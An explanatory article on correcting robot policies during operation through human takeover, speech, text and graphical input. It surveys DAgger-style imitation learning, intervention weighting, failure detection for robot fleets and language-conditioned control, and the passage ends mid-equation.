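# Correcting learning machines while they work: takeover, speech, text and graphical input

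## What does it mean to correct a learning machine while it works?

Correcting a learning machine while it works means changing its behaviour through human input during a task or just after it. The machine may be a robot arm, a vehicle or a software agent that operates a computer. The person who watches and corrects it, called the instructor, may be an expert operator or an ordinary user. Each input is called a correction, and the instructor gives it through one of several channels: taking the controls, speaking, typing, or marking an image or display.

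Correcting a robot while it works is faster than the usual way of fixing its faults. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) note that engineers still mostly collect new examples and retrain the robot for each new setting, although the person watching can usually name the fault in one sentence.

### An arm that stops short of a cup

A robot arm is trying to pick up a cup, but it stops two centimetres short and closes its gripper on air. The learned function that produces this movement is called the policy. It takes in what the robot observes, such as camera images and joint angles, and outputs the next action. One attempt at the task by a policy, from start to end, is called a rollout.

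Many robot policies come from behaviour cloning. A person steers the arm through the task many times while a computer records the observations and the person's actions. Training then adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers inside the network that fix its behaviour, until its outputs match the recorded actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, gives the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

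L = −E[log π(a | h, g)]

Here a is the action the person took, h is the history of observations, g is the task, and π(a | h, g) is the probability the policy assigns to that action. E is an average over the demonstrations. The quantity is small when the policy assigns high probability to the person's action at each recorded moment, but it has no term for whether the cup ends up in the gripper.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the cup" and outputs robot actions. Developers start with a model trained on web images and text, then train it on robot data. *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey by Kadam and Parsa (2026), reports that most recent VLAs have three to seven billion parameters. The standard way to fit a VLA to a particular robot or task is fine-tuning, which means training it further on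 new data. *Physical AI* reports that adaptations of the VLA OpenVLA used 10 to 150 demonstrations, while those of π0, another VLA, used from about five to more than a hundred hours of data.

The two-centimetre miss is a realistic fault. Kwon and colleagues observe that after the camera position or table height changes, a VLA often still approaches, grasps and transports in the right order but gets an amount wrong, so the grasp is a few centimetres too shallow.

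### Why copied behaviour drifts

The people who recorded the demonstrations rarely missed the cup. Their recordings hold many images of an open gripper around a cup, but few or none of a closed gripper just in front of one, which is what the cameras show after the miss. Because the policy was trained on few or no examples of this situation, its next action is likely to be further off than the last. The arm may knock the cup over, or carry an empty gripper across the table and open it above the saucer.

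Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets. In this case, the policy's own mistakes cause it. The problem is as old as the method, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces it to Pomerleau's 1988 work.

How fast errors can grow depends on the kind of action. For discrete outputs, such as words or chess moves, earlier theory limits the growth to a polynomial in the number of steps. Robot movements are continuous, and for these Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct control problems where errors can grow much faster, even though disturbances die away on their own and the expert acts smoothly and consistently. In these problems, any smooth, deterministic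 policy that learns only from the expert's recordings can make errors in operation that exceed its error on the recordings by a factor exponential in the length of the task. The proof uses a pair of systems that the recordings are too few to tell apart, and any policy that copies the expert well will destabilise one of them.

This is a worst case, and current methods partly avoid it. Simchowitz and colleagues found in simulations that policies that output several actions at a time drifted less, and they also prove that sufficiently varied demonstrations keep the drift small. Still, a low error on recorded data is weak evidence that the arm will pick up the cup, because the recordings lack the right actions for the situations that the policy itself brings about. An instructor supplies such an action by correcting the arm when it is two centimetres short of the cup. The DAgger algorithm turns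 this idea into a training procedure by collecting expert actions in the states the learner reaches.

### The correction loop

The machine first acts on its own while the instructor watches, and the instructor has to notice a fault before correcting it. In the user study for *Q-OIL* (2026), a method for learning from human interventions, eight people familiar with remote robot control supervised a simulated robot as it trained on three tasks. They tended to step in when its progress stalled. If that pattern holds elsewhere, instructors will correct an arm that hovers in front of a cup sooner than one that closes smoothly in the wrong place. The human action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, on the researchers' reference measure of action quality.

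Next the instructor sends an input and the machine changes course. Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, built a two-armed robot with a high-level policy that issues short instructions in language and a low-level policy that turns each instruction into movement. A user who sees a fault says "stop" and then a correction, such as "move a bit to the left". This correction temporarily replaces the high-level policy's instruction, and the low-level policy acts on it immediately.

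The last step is to discard the event or store it. If the system discards it, the correction helps only the current rollout, and the next one starts with the same fault. Storing the event makes a lasting change possible. Shi and colleagues store the sentence with the matching observations, and they include data from the two seconds before the interruption because people need time to react. They later fine-tune the high-level policy on these records.

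All this forms a closed loop. In control engineering, as Kadam and Parsa define it, closed-loop control uses fresh observations at every step, while open-loop control executes a plan without new observations. The same distinction applies to the instructor. "Pick up the cup", said once at the start, is open loop from the instructor's side, since nobody yet knows where the gripper will stop. "Two centimetres further" is closed loop because it responds to where the gripper is now. A VLA given a single starting instruction can still run in closed loop using its cameras, but it gets no further input from the person.

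A correction can also arrive in time but take effect too late. Many policies compute a chunk of future actions in one pass, and the robot executes part of the chunk before the policy processes new images and instructions. An arm that executes 25 actions at 50 per second runs for half a second between updates, which is long enough for the gripper to close. Unless the system can interrupt the chunk, a spoken correction can't take effect until the next update. A takeover, in which the instructor temporarily controls the movements directly, avoids this delay because the controls bypass the policy.

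Some corrections are based on one rollout and applied in another. In Kwon and colleagues' system, a person watches a failed attempt and writes a single sentence, which the system applies at the same seconds of later attempts at that task. The system does not adjust the correction to how each new attempt is going.

### Where a correction can land

An instructor's input can change the action, the current command or context, the machine's estimate of the goal, or the weights. Saying "further forward" to the arm in front of the cup could change any of these, and the consequences differ considerably.

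A correction to the action changes only the robot's movement, for example by moving the arm two centimetres further. The instructor may push the gripper, steer it with a joystick, or have software add an offset. Kwon and colleagues write the last case as a′ = a + δ, where a is the policy's own action and δ is a short bias derived from the instructor's sentence. The policy stays frozen, meaning that its weights do not change. It can also keep running during the correction. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, describes an interface called CR-DAgger that lets an operator make small continuous adjustments without interrupting the policy. A correction to the action can move the arm to places the policy would never have reached by itself, but it conveys only movement, so an offset cannot express "the other cup".

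A correction to the command or context changes what the policy receives, but the policy still generates the movement. For example, the instructor says "go a little further before you close", and that sentence replaces the current instruction or is added to it. This works only if training has linked such sentences to movements, so Shi and colleagues recorded small adjustments, with spoken descriptions, among their training examples. In an agent built on a language model, the correction goes into the text that the model processes before its next step.

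Some machines compute their movements from an explicit estimate of what the person wants, such as a list of features with an importance attached to each. Suppose the arm stops short of the cup because its estimate gives too much importance to avoiding fragile objects. If an instructor pulls the gripper towards the cup, the pull is evidence that this importance is too high, and the machine can lower it and plan again. Its reach for a wine glass will also change, because it uses the same estimate. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that revises a similar internal representation from typed corrections. In its user experiment, participants had to convey assigned preferences, such as avoiding electronics when carrying coffee. A correction might fix the behaviour at once, but a later change in the surroundings could still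 reveal another mismatch.

Engineers can use corrections to change the policy's weights by adding the corrected attempt to the training data and fine-tuning. In later rollouts, the policy gets further through the task without help. This is the slowest route, and it can also affect other tasks because the policy uses the same weights for all of them.

The choice between these places should depend on the cause of the fault. If someone has bumped the camera and every reach now falls two centimetres short, a fixed offset corrects them all with little effort. If the arm misjudges only tall cups, the same offset would drive the gripper into a short cup, and training on examples of both tall and short cups would be safer. One input can also make two changes. In the system of Shi and colleagues, a spoken sentence changes the current command immediately and the weights of the high-level policy later,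 while the low-level policy stays frozen.

### The four channels compared

*MOMO* (Knauer, Fiorini and colleagues, 2026) combined hand guidance, spoken or typed language, and a graphical display on one industrial arm and let visitors to a 2025 trade fair try them. Visitors used their hands for small spatial adjustments and their voices for changes such as "avoid the red box". They used the display to inspect a path before and after a change, and to drag points on the path into place. These observations come from a demonstration, without measured success rates, but they match what each channel physically conveys.

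The speed and reliability of direct control depend heavily on the device. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people taught a robot arm three tasks. Wrapping a cable took them 24 seconds on average when they guided the arm by hand, 65 with a joystick and 75 with hand gestures. The joystick was most reliable on a simple peg-picking task, where 99.2 per cent of its replays succeeded, against 88.0 per cent for hand guidance. The study timed complete demonstrations, so its figures indicate effort but are little help in estimating the delay of a correction made mid-run. More complex robots take more skill to control. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, assumes that human takeovers vary in quality, and cites earlier work in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover caused abrupt jumps.

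Speech carries about 39 bits per second across 17 languages, according to the review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). Estimates for movement conflict. One puts all human behavioural output near 10 bits per second, but its critics reply that this limit applies to deliberate thought and leaves out the unconscious control of movement. The 10-bit estimate is lower than the figure for speech alone, so the two can hardly be measuring the same thing. Typing is slower than talking. In *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages* (2016), people entered English on a phone at about 153 words per minute by voice and 52 by keyboard. Composing a useful correction takes longer than either rate implies. Kwon and colleagues needed 40 to 80 seconds to write each correction for a real robot.

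| Channel | Bandwidth | Delay | Skill and equipment | What it can express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Disputed; several dimensions of movement at once | Very short once the instructor has the controls | Practice; force sensors and safe access for hand guidance, or a joystick or hand tracker | Exact position, path and timing; no reasons |
| Speech | About 39 bits per second | Time to speak, plus recognition and interpretation | Microphone; a machine that responds to language | Objects, constraints and preferences; rough distances |
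| Text | About a third the speed of speech on a phone | Often tens of seconds | Keyboard; a machine that responds to language | As speech, with a written record that is easy to check and reuse |
| Marks on an image or display | No standard figure; one drag can set a whole position | Usually a pause to draw and check | Screen and a view of the workspace aligned with the robot | Points, paths and regions; little about force or reasons |

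Bandwidth matters less for the cup than you might think from the table, because "two centimetres forward" contains very little information. The hard part is judging the distance. Someone who moves the gripper by hand conveys that distance without having to convert it into words or units.

### How this differs from preference ratings

Developers of language models already use human judgement on a large scale, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how people compare two responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and training then adjusts the policy to score well on that model while keeping it close to its starting point. Much of this happens before release. Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy improves, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement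 Learning* (2026) calls online RLHF, but raters still only compare responses and don't intervene while the model is carrying out a task.

With pairwise comparison, a rater would watch two recordings of the arm, one in which the gripper stops two centimetres short and one in which it stops one centimetre short, and choose the closer attempt. That choice provides at most one bit of information. It leaves out the direction and size of the error, and it doesn't help the person waiting for the cup. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) call pairwise comparison a very limited way to give feedback and argue for richer forms, including demonstrations and comments on observed actions.

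Ratings do have an advantage where a person can recognise a good result but can't produce one. However, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) points out that non-experts find it hard to compare or rate outputs in software development, and tests feedback during the work as a training signal instead. Corrections can also be turned into preferences later, because a stored correction implies that the instructor preferred the corrected movement to the original. Some of the systems that Kwon and colleagues review do this and learn a reward from the preferences.

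## What does a machine learn when a person takes over the controls?

When an instructor takes the controls of a robot arm that has stopped short of a cup, the system can record what the cameras showed and how the instructor moved the arm. The policy can then learn from these recordings how to recover. Most current methods are based on DAgger, although in DAgger the expert mainly supplies labels and does little of the steering.

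### DAgger and its error bounds

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, as a loop:

1. The expert performs the task, and training fits a first policy to the recordings.
2. The current policy attempts the task, and the system records every state it reaches.
3. The expert supplies the right action for each of those states.
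4. The system adds the new pairs of state and action to all the earlier ones, trains the next policy on the whole collection and goes back to step 2.

If the arm stops two centimetres short of the cup, the expert labels that state "move forward", and the next policy trains on that label. In a more general version, the robot randomly executes either the expert's action or its own at each step of data collection. The probability of choosing the expert's action, β, decreases from round to round. After the last round, engineers keep the policy that did best in validation.

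Ross and colleagues compare this with behaviour cloning through the total cost J of a run of T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Suppose that a cloned policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. Then

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The square arises because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can then spoil all the steps after it. With enough rounds, DAgger produces a policy that satisfies

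J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + a constant

Here ε_N is the error rate of the best available policy, averaged over the states that the learner's own attempts reached. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on.

In a task of 100 steps with an error rate of 1 per cent, the extra cost of behaviour cloning can reach 100² × 0.01 = 100. That is a fault at every step, so the bound rules nothing out. Actual losses can be smaller but still large. For a sequence problem in which each prediction depends on the one before, a formula cited by Ross and colleagues gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps. For DAgger with u = 1, the extra cost is at most 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1, plus the constant. If a wrong action takes five steps to repair, the 1 rises to 5.

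This comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because its error rate covers the awkward states that the learner reached, where 1 per cent may be much harder to achieve. The proof also needs a strongly convex training loss, which deep networks generally lack, and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. In addition, u can be as large as T. For example, if the arm knocks the cup off the table, even the expert can't finish the task, and the bound returns to 100. Both bounds also count disagreements, which suits discrete choices better than continuous movements, where errors can grow exponentially.

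DAgger worked well on simple problems. Ross and colleagues used a human player's joystick labels to train a controller to steer a kart in a racing game. Extra laps by the player didn't help the cloned controller, because the laps were all alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds of about 1,000 labels each, and it never did after 15 rounds. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The cloned controller often got stuck against them, but the controller trained with DAgger learned to get free in later rounds.

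### Why labelling without control is hard

A planning program can label any state exactly, but a person has to imagine what the robot should have done without seeing the result. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, tested this with ten students, who taught a small arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then added 40 more demonstrations for one policy and 40 labelled robot attempts for another. To label an attempt, they watched it on half-speed video and used a mouse to show the movement the robot should have made. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, and those trained partly on labels about 40 per cent.

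Five of the students later drove the arm and then labelled the same movements through the video interface. The correlation between what they did and what they labelled was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending or retracting the arm. People's labels were therefore a poor record of their own skill. The robot's bad attempts also led into states that needed harder manoeuvres, such as backing out of the cluster, and the study can't show how much each cause contributed to the gap.

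Laskey and colleagues also proved that DAgger can settle on the wrong policy even with unlimited data. Their example uses a policy that must choose the same direction everywhere, so it is weak evidence about large networks. In their simulations with a perfect expert, DAgger beat plain demonstrations when the policy was a simple linear model, but the two methods performed similarly when the policy was flexible enough to represent the expert. For modern policies, the stronger objection to DAgger is the difficulty it poses for people.

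According to *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), people steer by watching how the vehicle responds. If the robot never executes their actions, they get no response. Executing some of their actions at random does not solve this, because the controls then seem to lag and people tend to overcorrect. The labels record those overcorrections instead of how the person would normally steer.

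### Letting the instructor decide

HG-DAgger, short for Human-Gated DAgger, gives a human instructor full control for as long as they want it. The policy drives until the instructor judges the situation unsafe. The instructor then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. In the version that Kelly and colleagues tried on a test car, the instructor took over by turning the wheel and returned control by pressing a button. The system added actions to the training data only while the instructor was driving, so the new data consisted entirely of recoveries.

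Kelly and colleagues write the combined behaviour as

π(x) = g(x) π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) π_N(o)

where π_H is the human, π_N is the learner and the gate g is 1 when the human judges state x to be unsafe and 0 otherwise. The human acts on the full state x, while the learner gets only an observation o. A driver may brake because of something that the car's sensors don't register, and no amount of training on that correction will teach the policy when to brake.

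The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. All the policies began with 10,000 expert actions and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than either DAgger or behaviour cloning. DAgger became unstable in its later rounds, when the driver's share of control had shrunk. This is consistent with the lagging-controls explanation but does not prove it. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road, while DAgger had one collision and one road departure, and behaviour cloning had one collision and six departures. Kelly and colleagues point out that the car covered too little ground for these differences to be strong statistical evidence.

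They also used the timing of the takeovers to measure risk. Their policy consisted of several networks, and they recorded how much the networks disagreed each time the driver stepped in. They set a threshold at the average disagreement over the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, runs that began above the threshold had about 12 times the collision rate of runs that began below it.

### How Sirius weights a takeover

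HG-DAgger leaves out everything that the policy did by itself, including long stretches of good work. Sirius, the system presented in *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023), uses more of each run. An operator watches a robot arm and takes over with a hand-held controller when something goes wrong. Sirius then sorts every recorded step into one of four classes: original demonstration, policy action, intervention, or pre-intervention (the steps just before a takeover).

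Each class gets a different weight in training. Interventions are scarce and come from the situations where the policy needs most help, so Sirius raises their share to half of the training signal. It gives pre-intervention steps no weight, because the operator's decision to step in suggests that the robot was already going wrong. Demonstrations keep their original share, and ordinary policy actions fill the rest. The weight of a step in class c is

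w = P*(c) / P(c)

where P(c) is the class's share of the recorded data and P*(c) is the share that Sirius assigns to it. The weight multiplies the usual behaviour cloning term, log π(a | s), for a step with state s and action a. The table works this out for a dataset with invented shares.

| Class | Share of recorded steps | Share in training | Weight per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 20% | 20% | 1 |
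| Policy action | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |
| Pre-intervention | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Intervention | 10% | 50% | 5 |

In this example, one second of takeover counts about eleven times as much as one second of ordinary operation. If the arm closes its gripper on air and the operator then moves it forward, the policy trains heavily on the forward movement and not at all on the early closing.

The length of the pre-intervention segment depends on how quickly people react. Liu and colleagues found that their operator took about two seconds, or 15 robot actions, to respond to a fault, and they set the segment to that length for every takeover. A slower operator would leave some faulty behaviour in the data as ordinary policy action, while a faster one would cause Sirius to discard sound behaviour.

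Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut over a column and hanging a tool, and on two real ones, inserting gears and packing a coffee pod. After three rounds of operation and retraining, its policies exceeded the best earlier methods by 8 per cent in simulation and 27 per cent on the real robot. The real-robot results come from 32 trials per method, with one training run each. Further simulations supported the weighting scheme. Performance fell when the researchers removed the special treatment of any class, and it peaked when interventions made up half of the training signal. A larger share left too little variety in the data.

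Most of the recorded data was not needed. When the researchers stored at most 500 runs, discarding those with the fewest interventions first, the policy performed as well as it did with the full record, or better. For the nut task, 500 runs were about 15 per cent of the total. The policy also reached a 90 per cent success rate in half as many passes through the data.

The share of steps under human control fell from round to round, and in the last round of gear insertion the robot worked alone most of the time. Liu and colleagues use this share to measure workload, but it leaves out the effort of monitoring the robot, which their operator had to do constantly even when it rarely needed help.

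### Who decides that the robot needs help?

HG-DAgger and Sirius are human-gated, meaning the person decides when to take over and therefore has to watch all the time. In a robot-gated method, software monitors the robot and calls the person. This frees the person for other work, but only if the software can detect trouble.

One sign of trouble is novelty, when the robot is in a state unlike those in its training data. But a robot can also fail in familiar states. Threading a ring over a peg is a normal part of the task, for example, yet an error of a few millimetres can make it fail. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines novelty with an estimate of risk. It trains several copies of the policy on different samples of the data and measures novelty by how much the copies disagree. For risk, it trains another network to estimate the chance that the current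 policy will reach the goal, with later success counting for less, and subtracts that estimate from one.

ThriftyDAgger hands control to the person when either measure exceeds its threshold. It takes control back only when the policy's proposed action is close to the person's and the risk has fallen below a stricter limit. The gap between the two risk limits prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth. The user chooses a budget, such as 1 per cent of steps, and the algorithm sets each handover threshold so that about 1 per cent of earlier states would exceed it.

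The budget limits calls because each one has a cost of its own. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as

B = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of switches to human control, I is the number of human actions per intervention and L is the time lost in switching, measured in robot steps. Suppose that L is 20. Ten interventions of five steps each cost 10 × (20 + 5) = 250, while two interventions of 25 steps cost 2 × (20 + 25) = 90, although the person performs 50 actions in both cases.

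In a simulated ring-and-peg task, the policy trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 73 of 100 unaided attempts, against 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for behaviour cloning. Without either the novelty or the risk test, it succeeded in 49. The comparison with HG-DAgger isn't entirely fair, because ThriftyDAgger handed over control less often but kept the person in control for longer, so it collected about twice as many human actions per successful attempt. On a real cable-routing task the results were close, with 12 successes in 15 attempts for ThriftyDAgger and 10 for HG-DAgger.

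The same researchers then had ten people supervise three simulated robots at once. Under the robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game between calls as a stand-in for other work, while under HG-DAgger they only watched the robots. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger are earlier methods that call the person when they predict a large difference between the robot's action and the person's. LazyDAgger also keeps the person in control for longer to reduce switching.

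| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | No card game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

People who gave the robots their full attention completed fewer tasks than people who played cards until ThriftyDAgger alerted them, and they reported more frustration and mental load. Hoque and colleagues suggest that watching three robots at once is difficult. People also found SafeDAgger frustrating, probably because it interrupted them constantly, so letting software decide when a person should take over helps only if it interrupts sparingly.

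Each session lasted 350 steps, so even ThriftyDAgger kept people at the controls for about half of it. At that rate, six such robots would take up all of one person's time.

### One operator, several robots

When several robots request help at once, someone has to decide which ones get it. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Fleet-DAgger* for groups of robots that share a pool of remote operators, an arrangement that companies such as Amazon and Waymo already used. They proposed a measure called return on human effort, which relates what the robots achieve to the human help they receive. In simulations with 100 robots, their best rule for assigning operators to robots achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. In a physical test, two remote operators helped four robot arms push blocks.

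Good allocation still depends on good alarms, which are most useful before a failure. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends Sirius to many tasks in a system called Sirius-Fleet. It uses a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show over the next steps. The system samples several possible futures, then a classifier checks them for signs of failure and a separate test measures how far the predicted states are from familiar ones. The classifier learns from the moments just before earlier takeovers, which the original Sirius gave no weight in training.

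An alarm in Sirius-Fleet prompts the operator to look and decide whether to take over, so the operator can dismiss a false alarm with a glance, without interrupting the robot. The system also adjusts its alarms to each task, making them less strict where the policy does well and stricter where it does badly. A person must still watch everything in the first round, because there are no takeovers yet to train the alarms on.

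More than 95 per cent of attempts succeeded when operators helped, both on 12 simulated household tasks and on 10 real ones. Over three rounds, the policies' unaided success rose by 13 per cent in simulation and 45 per cent on the real robot. Liu and colleagues caution that only five operators took part and that the tasks were slow enough for a person to correct mistakes easily. Tasks such as catching or throwing would leave much less time for correction.

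*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) does not need earlier takeovers or failures to learn when to raise an alarm. Its detector compares the robot's run so far with every successful demonstration, using the policy's internal representation of the images. The comparison relies on optimal transport, a method that finds the matching between two sequences with the smallest total difference. If even the closest demonstration is a poor match, the detector signals a failure. The robot's request then joins a queue, and the system assigns it to the next idle operator.

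ARMADA also changes the state from which the operator takes over. The operator may not be able to fix a spilled cup of marbles or a mug lying on its side by remote control, so the robot moves back to where it was before the trouble began while a person puts the objects back. The operator then demonstrates the difficult part from a state that the policy is likely to reach again.

Yu and colleagues compared ARMADA with Sirius on four real tasks, including hanging a mug and folding a towel. Over three rounds, ARMADA raised the success rate by 25.9 per cent on average, more than four times the improvement from Sirius. The share of time under human control fell by 23.3 percentage points, against 8.8 for Sirius, although ARMADA began with more human control because of the rewinding. Much of the gain in success came from the rewinding, since the gain shrank noticeably when the researchers switched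 it off. When three robots worked in parallel for 20 minutes at a time, the system gathered more than twice as much takeover data as with one robot.

The detector's accuracy averaged nearly 95 per cent, but its performance varied considerably between tasks. In a further comparison with other detectors, it caught 98 per cent of failures when pouring marbles but only 78 per cent when hanging a mug, and it raised false alarms in about 18 per cent of the successful mug runs. If no one is watching when the detector misses a failure, no one will step in. The detector also responds late to subtle faults and can mistake a slow success for a failure. People still have to reset the scene by hand, so three robots in one room are easier to look after than three in different buildings.

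Even after takeovers and retraining, the ARMADA policy still misjudged the rotation of a mug or how deep the gripper sat on a cup. Yu and colleagues attribute these errors to perception. A takeover shows the right movement for a given image, but that helps little if the policy can't tell two images apart.

### Delay and uneven skill

People take time to notice a fault, and the delay matters more in faster tasks. A robot arm hovering over a cup loses little in the two seconds that Sirius allows. In one of Kelly and colleagues' simulations, a car starts at four to five metres per second. At that speed it would travel eight to ten metres in two seconds, on a road with an obstacle about every 30 metres. Kelly and colleagues therefore rule out their method where people can't recognise and respond to danger quickly.

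Robot-gated systems remove some of this delay but add other delays. The detector needs evidence before it raises an alarm, the request may wait in a queue, and an operator who was busy elsewhere has to work out what the robot was doing. Prediction, as in Sirius-Fleet, can recover some of this time. Rewinding makes the delay matter less for learning, because the operator restarts from a point before the fault, but it can't undo damage.

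The takeover may also be poor, as the *Q-OIL* user study found, but Sirius gives every intervention step the same high weight, so a clumsy takeover counts as much as a skilled one. One safeguard would be to check whether the correction improved the outcome before training on it.

Little of the evidence shows how much instructors differ. The original Sirius experiments used one operator per task, and Liu and colleagues note that the results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance of risk. A cautious operator intervenes early and often, correcting a lot of behaviour that would have turned out fine, while one who tolerates more risk waits longer and makes fewer corrections, mostly of serious faults.

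### What recent systems have kept

The DAgger loop is still used in systems built on large pretrained policies. *Value as Memory* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the VLA π0.5 and includes a stage called Online DAgger. In this stage the policy works, people take over when necessary, and training uses the new data before the next round. The three tasks (assembling a box, folding laundry and putting together a magnetic toy bus) are longer than most of those in the earlier studies.

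The main change is that Yu and colleagues use the run-up to a takeover as evidence of failure, whereas Sirius left it out of policy training. They train a value function, a network that estimates how close the robot is to completing the task, on two versions of the same run. The part from the start to the takeover counts as a failed attempt with no reward, while the full run, including the person's rescue, keeps its actual outcome. The value function can thus learn both that a state usually leads to trouble and that recovery from it is possible. RLIF, an earlier method, goes further and uses the intervention itself as a reward signal.

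Other recent systems draw the boundary differently. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes TIDE, which labels each chunk of 50 actions as human or robot and discards chunks that mix the two. It removes nothing else around a takeover, so the two seconds of faulty movement before the person reacts may stay in the data as robot behaviour. The label helps to keep this movement apart from human actions, and TIDE sets the policy to its human mode when the robot works alone.

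Instructors can also withdraw earlier than before. In the last stage of training, Yu and colleagues collect no new corrections. The robot practises alone and learns from whether each attempt succeeds, and training still reuses the stored takeovers. Across the three tasks, the online stages together raised average success by 32.8 per cent over offline training with the same budget. That figure is for the whole online method, so it doesn't measure how much the takeovers contributed.

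## How can a spoken correction change what a robot is doing?

Unlike a takeover, a spoken correction works only if some trained part of the system can turn the words into the right movement. A policy trained only on whole tasks, such as "put the cup on the saucer", has not learned to move two centimetres when someone says "a bit to the right". Kwon and colleagues avoid this problem by turning a written sentence into an offset outside the policy, but systems that respond in the middle of a movement usually train on fine-grained commands from the start.

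### From microphone to movement

Usually, a microphone records the instructor and a speech recogniser turns the recording into text. A language encoder then turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The policy takes in this embedding along with its camera images.

*Yell At Your Robot* uses a common technique, FiLM, to combine the two. From the embedding, a small network computes a scale γ and a shift β for each image feature h, and the policy continues with

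h′ = γh + β

The same image can therefore lead to one movement after "higher" and another after "to the left".

The policy has to learn these links from examples, which Shi and colleagues collected by live narration. An operator named a skill aloud and then steered the robot's arms through it, while the speech recogniser Whisper transcribed the words. To choose which small adjustments to record, the researchers ran partly trained policies and noted when an operator wished they could tell the robot to adjust. Their largest dataset, for packing a bag, has 1,170 recordings with 41,517 labelled segments and 1,054 different commands.

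Even a policy with this kind of training can fail on unfamiliar wording. *RoboThink* (2026) pairs a robot policy with a supervising AI agent. Rewording the instructions caused the policy to fail in about half of its episodes. One rewording replaced "turn on the stove" with "The stove needs to be on now".

Transcribing speech adds delay and can introduce errors. In *Audio-Language-Action Models with Direct Speech Conditioning for Robotic Manipulation*, Nan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided transcription by feeding speech directly to a version of the vision-language-action model π0.5. Their model responded in a third of the time that a pipeline with a speech recogniser took, and its task success remained competitive.

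A transcript also loses tone of voice. *Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm* (2026) tests this with a robot that lifts a bottle and then receives a one-word response. "Yes!" means it has the right bottle, and "Yes?" means it should switch to the other one, but the transcript is "Yes" both times.

A robot also needs training examples of interruptions. *VITA-E* (2025) created them by inserting a new input, such as "Stop!", at a random point in existing recordings of robot movements.

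### LILAC: a phrase that changes the joystick

A robot gripper can move along three axes and rotate about three more, but a typical joystick has only two axes. People who steer an assistive arm from a wheelchair must therefore keep switching the joystick between pairs of movements, which is tiring and imprecise. In *No, to the Right*, Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023) built a system called LILAC, in which the person keeps steering and uses phrases to change what the joystick does.

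The central equation is

a = Bz

Here z holds the two joystick values, a is the resulting gripper movement, given as six numbers, and B is a six-by-two matrix that a network computes from the phrase and the current situation. Each column of B is a direction of movement. For example, after the user says "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pressing the joystick down moves the gripper towards the book. If the book later reaches the shelf at the wrong angle, the user says "tilt down a little bit". The network then computes a new B, and pressing left now rotates the gripper.

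The user chooses the direction with a phrase and controls the distance by hand, so they don't have to put it into words. The system also makes the two columns perpendicular and equal in length so that the two joystick axes don't duplicate each other.

Cui and colleagues had no recordings of people using such a joystick. They trained a second network to compress each demonstrated movement from six numbers to two, which B then expanded back to six. Training minimised the squared difference between the original and reconstructed movements, so B had to contain the directions the demonstrators had used in that situation. After training, the person's joystick input replaces the compressed numbers.

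Some phrases depend on where objects are, such as "towards the blue marker", while "to the left" does not. LILAC uses the language model GPT-3 to tell them apart. GPT-3 sets a gate α to 1 or 0, and the system computes

h = α · h_state + (1 − α) · b

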